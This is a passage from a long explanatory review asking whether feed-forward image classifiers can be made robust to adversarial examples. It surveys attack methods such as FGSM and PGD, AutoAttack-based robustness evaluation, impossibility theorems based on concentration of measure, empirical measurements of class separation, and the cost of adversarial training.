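# Can feed-forward image classifiers be made robust to adversarial examples?

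## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, as a grid of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed list. The best ones have been neural networks since about 2012, and they share a weakness. Someone who knows a network's internals can alter a photograph of a school bus so slightly that no person would notice, and the network will label the result "ostrich". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. More than a decade of work has reduced the weakness for some kinds of alteration, but nobody has removed it, and specialists still disagree about whether anyone can.

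Most of the networks in this dispute are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass once from input to output, with no loops. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) trains a small network with the usual parts to sort pictures of clothing. Its input is a 28-by-28 grid of grey pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. The first layer slides 32 filters across the picture. At each position, a filter multiplies the nine pixels under it by nine weights and adds up the results. This produces 32 maps, each showing where one small pattern occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. A second layer, with 64 filters, does the same to those maps and leaves 3,136 numbers. A final layer turns these into ten weighted sums, one score per type of clothing, and the network picks the type with the highest score.

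Training adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how badly its scores fit the correct label. The gradient of the loss shows whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and training repeatedly makes small changes to all the weights in the direction that lowers it. Nearly every attack in this literature starts with the same calculation, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient for the pixels instead, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the loss.

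### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a wrong label they had chosen, and found one for practically every picture they tried. The altered pictures often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer, and it was evidence that the effect wasn't peculiar to one network.

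The pattern of a change to an image matters far more than its size. The statistician Cosma Shalizi highlights a comparison on handwritten digits in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). Adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a typical size of 0.1 left it at 51%.

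### How large is a small change?

To compare attacks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The two most common norms are L-infinity, the largest change to any one pixel value, and L2, the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values).

The same L2 length means a smaller change per input when an image has more inputs. Dividing the length by the square root of the number of inputs gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per input, the measure Szegedy and colleagues used for their digits. The budgets below are standard for two sets of test images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of colour images, each with 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours = 3,072 inputs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes and usually 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs per image.

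| Budget | Most that one value can change | Most that values can typically change | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | about 128/255 | 2.3/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 4/255 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

Pixel values usually come in 256 steps, so 8/255 means eight steps up or down. The L2 attacker on CIFAR-10 can make a much smaller total change but may concentrate it all in one place. Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. Tanay and Griffin (2016) pointed out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that changing one corner pixel by ε has the same L-infinity size as changing every pixel by ε.

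### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes matter, and most later work starts from its explanation. The simplest possible classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. Adding a change η to the picture x moves the score from w·x to w·x + w·η. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the score most by changing every value by exactly ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score then rises by ε × m × n. Because n can be very large, the score can change a lot even when each pixel changes very little.

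Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score shifts by about 0.96 with 3,072 inputs and about 47 with 150,528. If the attacker picks the signs at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.02 for the smaller image and 0.12 for the larger one. The aligned pattern therefore shifts the score about 55 times as much as random noise in the smaller image and 388 times as much in the larger one, even though the size of each pixel's change is the same. This fits the digit results well.

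Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, are built from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. If so, a single step along the gradient should be enough to fool them. Their fast gradient sign method takes that step by adding ε times the sign of the loss gradient to each pixel. On handwritten digits, with a rather visible ε of 0.25, a deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers.

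Tanay and Griffin found the argument unconvincing. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image grows, the ordinary score w·x also grows with n, so the ratio between the attacker's shift and the score stays constant. They enlarged digit images from 28 to 200 pixels a side and trained a linear classifier on each size. The L2 length needed to fool it on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31, which is about 0.16 times the side length in pixels in both cases. They also built two classes of images with noise on the left half and a solid right half, black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier separates these classes without having adversarial examples, because an attacker has to turn the right half grey to cross the boundary, and a person can see that change.

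The worked example needs another correction, because real weights get smaller as pictures get larger instead of staying at 0.01. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) proves that for many standard designs, before training, the damage from an aligned L-infinity change grows with the square root of the number of inputs. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many inputs as CIFAR-10 pictures, so the shift in the example would grow sevenfold, from 0.96 to about 6.7, rather than to 47.

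The evidence on whether networks are close to linear at this scale is mixed. Many networks are made of flat pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. These networks are therefore not exactly linear along that path, but they could still be close to linear, since neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved something close to the original claim for networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. Over the relevant distance, the gradient hardly changes, and one step along it flips the decision with probability at least 95%. The step's length is of the order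 of the picture's L2 length divided by √n. The proof does not cover trained networks. The linear account explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it does not settle how vulnerable a trained network must be.

### Attacks, and why robust accuracy is an upper bound

On a curved loss surface, the best direction changes from point to point, so several short steps do better than one long one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack. PGD starts at the original picture or at a random point within the budget. At each step it computes the gradient, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range to the nearest allowed value. Durgule used 20 steps of ε/4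 from each of three random starts, and counted the network as fooled on a picture if any of the three attempts succeeded. The fast gradient sign method is the special case of a single step of size ε. Both are white-box attacks, meaning that they use the network's weights and gradients.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, in principle, the share that it labels correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead publish the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under the attacks they tried. This figure is an upper bound on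 robust accuracy, because a better attack may fool the classifier on more of the pictures. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, which is often very pessimistic.

Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think the upper bound is close to the true value. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

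Many published robustness figures turned out to be far too high, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of the reasons. One is that when a network is extremely confident, the probability it gives to the correct label rounds to 1, the computed gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but on one published defence it restored the gradient and exposed the weakness. A badly chosen step size can also stall the attack.

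Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the pictures that survived the ones before:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size;
- the same method with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect;
- a search for the smallest change that flips the label;
- a black-box attack, which uses no gradients and only queries the network's output.

Croce and Hein tested over 50 classifiers from 35 papers with AutoAttack. Nearly all had lower robust accuracy than published, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

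RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. It uses fixed test images and the budgets in the table above. For each classifier, it lists clean and robust accuracy, along with any lower figure that a later attack has produced. One entry, for example, fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% after testers added attacks crafted on the network its builders had started from. Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because standard attacks fail on these for reasons that often have nothing to do with robustness. These exclusions make the ranking more reliable, but they also mean that the leaderboard provides little evidence about designs that reach an answer by iterating. That matters to anyone who suspects that classifiers are vulnerable because they process each image in a single pass.

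AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) repeats the old warning that weak or badly configured attacks overstate robustness. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) examined 186 robust models from the leaderboard and found that papers rarely give the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended network, so readers cannot tell how much the defense reduced clean accuracy.

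### What counts as a mistake

All of this assumes that the altered picture has a correct label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to cause a mistake. Contrary to two common misunderstandings, the change need not be imperceptible, and the mistake need not be one that people would avoid. If the definition required either, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition, but whether they exist is a question for experiment. For some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, the right answer does not depend on people. The correct label for an altered photograph is harder to define because the photograph no longer records a real scene. As a working rule, the paper keeps the label that people gave the clean picture and assumes that a small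 change does not alter the true class.

Theorists have used at least three definitions of a successful attack, which *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino et al., 2026) sets out. The first requires only that the classifier's label changes, the second that the new label is wrong for the altered picture, and the third that the new label is wrong for the original picture. The three nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. However, an attack on a perfect classifier can never succeed under the second definition, but it can under the first if the alteration changes the picture's true class. A proof that adversarial examples are inevitable can therefore hold under one definition but not apply under another.

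### Four questions in one

"Can it be achieved at all?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

- Does a robust classifier exist? This depends on the pictures. If most pictures of one class lie within the budget of pictures of another, no classifier of any kind can be robust.
- Can anyone learn it at a feasible cost in data, computing and network size?
- Can a feed-forward network be one? In principle yes, if anything can: Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with one large enough hidden layer can approximate any function. The theorem is silent on how large the layer must be and on whether training would ever get there.
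- Robust by what standard? A classifier can withstand every change within 8/255 and still fail on a slightly rotated picture. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and the alternative standard, human perception, has no agreed formula.

The competing views concern different items on this list. One is that robustness is impossible in high dimensions because nearly every point there lies close to a boundary, as David Choi suggested at the 2014 reading group for which Shalizi wrote his notes. Another is that robust networks are possible but hard to learn, and in 2017 Mądry and colleagues called secure networks "within reach". A third is that the feed-forward design is at fault, since the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feed-forward ones and people seem unaffected by these perturbations. One reply is that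 brains may be just as vulnerable, and have seemed safe only because no attacker has ever had access to a brain's weights and gradients.

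## The case that robustness is impossible in high dimensions

The impossibility argument is geometric, and all it assumes about a classifier is that it sometimes errs. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set that is not tiny, a property called concentration of measure. If images fill such a space and a good classifier gets 1% of them wrong, nearly all the images it gets right are close to one it gets wrong, so an attacker can cause an error with a small change. A better training method or a new architecture would not then help.

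### The argument for Gaussian data

Suppose a picture is a list of d independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square of each number is 1 on average, so the picture's length is close to √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture (d = 3,072) and 388 for an ImageNet picture (d = 150,528).

Suppose a classifier errs on every picture x for which w·x is above 2.33, where w is some direction of length 1. Whatever d is, w·x follows the same bell curve as a single pixel, so the classifier errs on 1% of pictures. Half of all pictures have w·x above zero, and every one of these is within a distance of 2.33 of an error. That distance is tiny compared with a picture's length of 388, even though it is large compared with the usual spread of w·x.

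A cleverer classifier might hide its errors in a compact ball or a remote corner, but this would not help. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, shows that the flat-sided error set above is already the hardest to reach. If an error set has probability m, the points within ε of it have probability at least

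Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + ε),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For m = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(m) is −2.33. Setting ε to 2.33 gives Φ(0), which is one half, and doubling ε gives 99%. The dimension d appears nowhere in the formula.

| Error rate | Half of all points lie within | Share of typical length, d = 3,072 | Share of typical length, d = 150,528 |
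|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 10.8% | 1.5% |

Greater accuracy adds little robustness. A classifier that makes one ten-millionth as many errors is only about two and a half times as hard to fool.

### Other spaces, and classifiers that never err

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with a known right answer. Every input lies on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which. They proved that if a classifier misclassifies a fraction m of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − m)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. For a given m, the error set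 that is farthest away on average is a cap around one pole. Most of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies near its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area extends almost to the equator.

Their networks behaved as the theorem predicts. One network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million random test points. An attack confined to the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Three network designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, all came close to the maximum robustness possible at their error rates.

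Robustness is possible on the spheres, but ordinary training tends not to achieve it. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and one is easy to write down for this task. It compares the input's length with 1.15, which gives the right answer under every change shorter than 0.15. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an optimal classifier, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as doing so. One network, whose hidden units square their inputs, reached a perfect solution when trained on unlimited data. With a million training points, the same design still made no errors on random tests, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the safe range and attacks succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues also started a network at a perfect solution and kept training it. Within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again, because training lowered the average loss while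 the worst-case loss rose.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated space, meaning one in which any set with at least half the probability lies close to almost everything. The proof first shows that at least half of all points lie within a distance b of an error. If fewer than half did, the remaining points would make up more than half, so almost everything, including some of the errors, would lie within b of them. But those remaining points are by definition farther than b from any error. Since the points within b of an error make up at least half the space, almost all points lie within b of them, and therefore within 2b of an error.

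Many textbook spaces are concentrated, including any list of n independent coordinates. In such a list, an attacker needs to change only about √n coordinates, up to a constant factor. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that the attacker can also find such changes in polynomial time, provided the error rate is not negligible, so the difficulty of the search doesn't protect classifiers in these spaces. But the coordinates must be independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody left open whether natural images form a concentrated space.

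Both results count an attack as successful only if the classifier's answer is wrong for the altered picture. Fawzi and colleagues count any change of label, so their theorem covers perfect classifiers too. They assume that pictures come from a smooth generator, a function that turns a list of d Gaussian numbers into a picture, where a step of length t in the list moves the picture by at most L × t. If no label covers more than half of the pictures, the share that have a differently labelled picture within a distance η is at least

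1 − √(π/2) × e^(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L this is 83%. The proof applies the Gaussian argument to the generator's input. For any given label, the other labels together cover at least half of the input space, so nearly every input is close to one with a different label. If pictures are scaled so that each is typically as long as its input, their length is about √d, where d is the number of values in the generator's input, not the number of pixels. A change of 2L is then small when L is much less than √d.

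The same reasoning explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, without assuming that the networks are similar inside. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if two classifiers disagree on only a small share δ of pictures, the guaranteed share of pictures on which a single small change fools both is only 2δ lower than the guaranteed share for one.

The limit is numerically loose, though. With a 100-input generator fitted to CIFAR-10, the theorem implies that a quarter of the pictures change label within a distance of 10% of their L2 norm. For an adversarially trained network of the time, the matching distance was 0.2%, so the network was about 50 times less robust than the theorem allows. If a picture's values have a root-mean-square of 0.5, 10% of its norm is about 2.8, more than five times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The theorem therefore allows a classifier to withstand every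 attack within that budget on at least three quarters of pictures.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, did without a generator. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a picture is a point in a cube with n dimensions. They assume that the classifier gives the label in question to at most half of the cube, and that the class is nowhere more than U times as dense as uniform static. A random picture from the class is then either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a picture with another label, with probability at least

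1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected using the proof. The theorem also has a version for the unit sphere, where the guaranteed probability is 1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2), and V limits the density in the same way. The attacker only has to move the picture out of its original class, so this version, too, applies even to a perfect classifier.

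For pure static, U is 1, and at least 99.3% of pictures lie within a distance of 1 from another label. That distance is short, since two random pictures of static the size of CIFAR-10 images are about 23 apart. But the bound weakens as U grows. At the usual budget of 0.5, it is above zero only if U is below 6.9, which means that no photograph of a cat can be more than about seven times as likely within its class as a given picture is within pure static.

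The cube theorem also guarantees almost nothing for L-infinity, the norm used in most of the field's benchmarks. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets come close to the bound, so a better proof couldn't strengthen it much. One example is a classifier that labels an image by whether a particular pixel is brighter than one half. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can change the label only when that pixel is already within 8/255 of one half, which happens in about 6% of pictures of static.

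### A theorem about all possible pictures

Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make no assumption about the data. They give every possible n-by-n image equal weight and consider any class that contains at most half of them. For any positive c, the fraction of images in the class that keep their label under every change to cn + 2 pixels is less than 2e^(−2c²). With c = 1.63, an attacker can change the label of at least 99% of the class by rewriting about 370 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. For an 8-bit colour image of that size, an L2 change of about 6.3 is also enough. The theorem covers only norms with a finite exponent, so it again excludes L-infinity.

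"Most" here means most of the possible pictures that a classifier puts in the class, and hardly any of those look like photographs. The pictures that a network labels "cat" include photographs of cats, but vastly more of them are near-static that happens to score highest for that label. Because photographs are such a tiny share of the class, a classifier could withstand these changes on every photograph ever taken without contradicting the theorem. The title is true of classes as sets of possible pictures, but it suggests something about photographs that Dai and Gifford did not prove.

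They also showed that no general limit can be much stricter. Their example is a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and checks whether the total is below half of the maximum. It can only tell dark pictures from bright ones, but it withstands changes to a number of values proportional to n, the same order as the limit.

### Do natural images meet the assumptions?

Shafahi and colleagues doubted that their own theorems settle the matter for real images. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but that limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm. Nobody knows the distribution of real images well enough to calculate it.

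"Are adversarial examples inevitable?" also tests whether high dimension itself makes classifiers vulnerable. The experiment enlarged the 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier then grows by a factor of exactly b. The L2 norm of the image grows by the same factor, so enlargement doesn't affect how robust a classifier can be relative to the image's norm. Yet networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool on larger digits. Adversarially trained networks followed the theory, withstanding changes with about twice the L2 norm when the side length doubled.

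Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attributed the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs. Digits lie close to simple, low-dimensional shapes, which makes U enormous and weakens the bound, whereas photographs vary in many more ways.

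If pictures lie exactly on a thin surface inside the cube, U is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues replied that one can add a little random noise to the pictures, which thickens the surface, and start the attack from the noisy pictures. This makes U finite but not small. They also considered other ways to escape the theorem's conclusion, such as letting the classifier answer "I don't know", but an attacker could then aim for that answer.

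Gilmer and colleagues had already found a sign that real images differ from spheres. A sphere varies equally in all directions, while MNIST varies a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most. They constructed an error set containing 1% of the digits, beyond a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation. The average digit was 6.59 away from this set. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. When they placed the boundary across a direction with little variation, the error set contained only 0.01% of the digits but was 0.084 away on average. For real images, the location of the errors can therefore matter far more than their number, which the isoperimetric argument rules out for spheres.

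#### Measured concentration

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) systematically searched the regions that hold a given share of the pictures for the one that gains the fewest pictures when it expands by ε in every direction. For L-infinity, they covered dense clusters of training pictures with boxes and used everything outside the boxes as the error region.

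On CIFAR-10, they found a region containing 5.9% of the test pictures, which grew to 18.1% when expanded by 8/255. As far as these samples show, concentration alone can't limit robust accuracy to less than about 82% at that budget. They then searched for a region to match the network of Mądry and colleagues, which misclassified 12.7% of clean pictures and 53.0% under attack. A region containing 14.2% of the pictures grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, the best region grew to 8.3%, while the network misclassified 10.7% under attack, so the network was already near the limit.

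The L2 results are even further from the theory. Expanding a region that contained 5.14% of CIFAR-10 by an L2 distance of 0.49 raised its share to 5.83%. If the pixels had been independent Gaussian values with a standard deviation of 0.25, the isoperimetric inequality would have required the share to grow to at least about 63%.

This is good evidence against concentration as the main cause of the vulnerability on CIFAR-10, but weaker evidence that robustness is achievable. A classifier would match these figures only if all its mistakes fell inside the chosen region. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues point out that learning such a classifier might be much harder than finding the region, or infeasible.

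#### Localised classes

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal et al., 2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. (The paper calls this "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure works against robustness.) Localisation is not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same small region, but a robust classifier does exist if the classes are also well separated.

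In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for localisation in photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures grouped according to the program that made them. They fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn). The average λ was between 0.8 and 1.3 for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and between 2.3 and 2.9 for pictures of 96 by 96, so the larger pictures were more localised.

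With values like these, the cube theorem provides no information. Its bound rises above zero only when the mean squared change per value exceeds about λ/π, which is at least 0.25, the change needed to turn an evenly mid-grey picture black. Real attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 0.000001 and 0.0001. The boxes are probably too small, because each class had only 300 to about 4,400 original pictures and even a 96-by-96 picture has 27,648 values. The researchers cropped, rotated and filtered the originals to produce 30,000 or more pictures per class. But λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the bound to rise above zero at the size of real attacks.

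The same researchers then trained 192 networks on pictures with sides of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, using four architectures, each with and without defences. Attacks needed less change per value as the pictures grew. This suggests that concentration isn't the only reason for adversarial examples, since localised classes might otherwise have been safe. The table gives the change that fooled the most robust network at each size on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The figures are converted from the published mean squared changes into the units used for budgets.

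| Pictures | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | L2 length, 64 pixels | L2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The total length of the change increased, but the length of the images grew by a factor of 6.25, so the change shrank relative to the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the networks or the geometry of the data caused this.

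A simple construction suggests that the vulnerability comes mostly from the networks rather than the size of the pictures. A classifier for 256-by-256 pictures can average each four-by-four block and pass the resulting 64-by-64 picture to a network built for that size. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so the combined classifier is at least as hard to fool, per value, as the small network is on the reduced pictures. It loses the fine detail and probably some clean accuracy, but it is still an ordinary feed-forward network, and the geometry of large pictures doesn't prevent it from working. The networks trained on 256-by-256 pictures were less robust than this in all three sets of pictures, so they were not at a fundamental limit.

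#### Distances between classes

Separation is harder to test than localisation. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took four sets of images and measured the L-infinity distance from each picture to the nearest one with a different label. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance was 0.212 between two training pictures and 0.220 between a test picture and a training picture. The first is about 54/255, and the usual attack size is 8/255. In a subset of ImageNet, the smallest distance in the training set was 0.180, against an attack size of 0.005. House-number photographs had the smallest separation, 0.094 against an attack size of 0.031. For the last two sets, Yang and colleagues first had to remove a handful of pictures that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

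They then proved that separation is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier chooses the class that contains the nearest possible picture. If an attacker changes a picture by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label can't change. For CIFAR-10, a separation of 0.212 gives an r of about 27/255, more than three times the usual attack budget.

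The proof is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look. The theorem depends on distances between whole classes, including pictures that nobody has taken, and random samples in high dimensions are nearly always far apart. If 50,000 pictures of pure static with 3,072 values each are labeled at random, the closest pair with different labels will still be about 0.9 apart, much farther than the closest such pair in CIFAR-10, even though the two classes overlap completely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They argue that close pairs from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. This argument is reasonable, but it does not establish that a classifier could learn the boundary between classes from the samples.

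A better reason to expect separation between classes is that people choose the labels. If a change of 8/255 never alters the label a person would give a photograph, then photographs of different classes are always more than 8/255 apart. This argument assumes that people are robust to such changes, which is an empirical question.

### Why the theorems cannot single out feed-forward networks

These proofs use only the set of pictures that receive each label, or the set that the classifier gets wrong, so they do not depend on layers, weights or the direction in which signals travel. A lookup table has such sets, and so does a recurrent network that runs for a second before it answers. Dai and Gifford describe a classifier in which a person at a monitor labels each picture or leaves it blank, and a computer stores the answers so that the same picture always gets the same label. Their theorem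 applies to this classifier too.

Nearly all possible pictures are static, so the person probably leaves at least half of them unlabelled. If so, the theorem covers the labelled pictures, and a small change can make most of them meaningless. Dai and Gifford don't find this paradoxical. Drawing a parachute in lines over static alters few pixels but gives the picture a meaning, and erasing the lines removes it. People can easily see such a change even though it is small in the norm. The theorems limit the size of a change in a norm, but none of them shows that the change must be invisible.

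Fawzi and colleagues similarly concluded that if a smooth generator with very many inputs could produce natural images, small changes would fool people as well as machines. So if people withstand all small changes, no such generator can produce natural images.

These theorems do not count against feed-forward networks in particular. If natural images satisfy the assumptions, the limit applies equally to brains and to networks with feedback, so changing the design would not lift it. If a brain is more robust than the limit allows, the assumptions are false, and the limit does not apply to feed-forward networks either. A feed-forward network could still fall much further below the limit than a brain does, but only evidence about how particular systems learn and respond could show that.

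## The case that robust feed-forward networks can be trained, at a cost

If the geometry of images leaves room for a robust classifier, something else must explain why nobody has trained one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible explanations for the vulnerability of every known classifier:

- no robust classifier exists;
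- one exists, but finding it takes too much training data;
- a modest amount of data is enough, but finding it takes too much computing;
- nobody has hit on the right training method yet.

Bubeck and colleagues thought that robust classifiers probably exist, since people seem to be robust, and suspected that the obstacle is the computation needed to learn one. Their list of possible obstacles omits network size, but Bubeck later showed that robustness can also require a larger network.

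### Adversarial training

The most successful method so far trains a network on attacked pictures. Earlier versions used one-step attacks, and Mądry and colleagues put the method in its standard form. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ: the average over pictures x with labels y of [ the maximum over changes δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

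If a network's loss on a set of pictures stays close to zero under every allowed change, no attack limited to those changes can succeed on those pictures, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

For CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, one round of training went as follows:

1. Hold the weights fixed and attack each picture in a small batch with PGD, taking seven steps of size 2/255 from a random start.
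2. Hold the attacked pictures fixed and make one ordinary update to the weights.
3. Discard the attacked pictures and start again with the next batch, because the new weights have different weak points.

Changing the weights in the second step also changes which attack is worst. By Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, a small step that lowers the loss at the current worst-case picture also lowers the worst-case loss, provided the loss is smooth. Real networks violate the theorem's conditions because their losses aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but in practice the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

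Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same as an ordinary weight update. With seven steps per update, adversarial training takes about eight times as much compute as ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps for handwritten digits, which takes about 41 times as much. Training with a single large step takes less compute but failed when the allowed perturbations were large. The networks learned to recognise the narrow set of pictures that the one-step attack produces, and PGD still fooled them.

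Small networks did not become robust under PGD training. Some that could learn the digits well from clean pictures ended up giving every picture the same label. Mądry and colleagues explained that a simple boundary between classes may separate the pictures themselves, but separating the whole box of allowed changes around each picture can take a more complicated one. On CIFAR-10, their network was ten times as wide as the standard one but still labelled only 45.8% of test pictures correctly under a 20-step attack.

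### The cost in data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a similar network until it could correctly classify essentially all of its training pictures under attack. It classified 47% of attacked test pictures correctly, then the best published figure, and about 87% of clean ones. Much of the robustness it had learned on the training pictures did not carry over to new ones.

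They suspected that 50,000 pictures were too few, and they built a simple model in which they could prove that robustness takes more data. The model has two classes, with mean pictures θ and −θ, and the values of θ have a typical size of 1. Each picture is its class's mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of its d values. σ can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4), because a classifier can average out the noise over many values.

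One example is enough for ordinary learning, whatever the dimension. The learner uses the example as the weights w, flipping its sign if it comes from the second class, and labels a new picture x by the sign of w·x. Suppose d is 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, every value of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 3.7. The signal in the score is then 3,072 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 810, so the classifier errs on roughly one new picture in 10,000.

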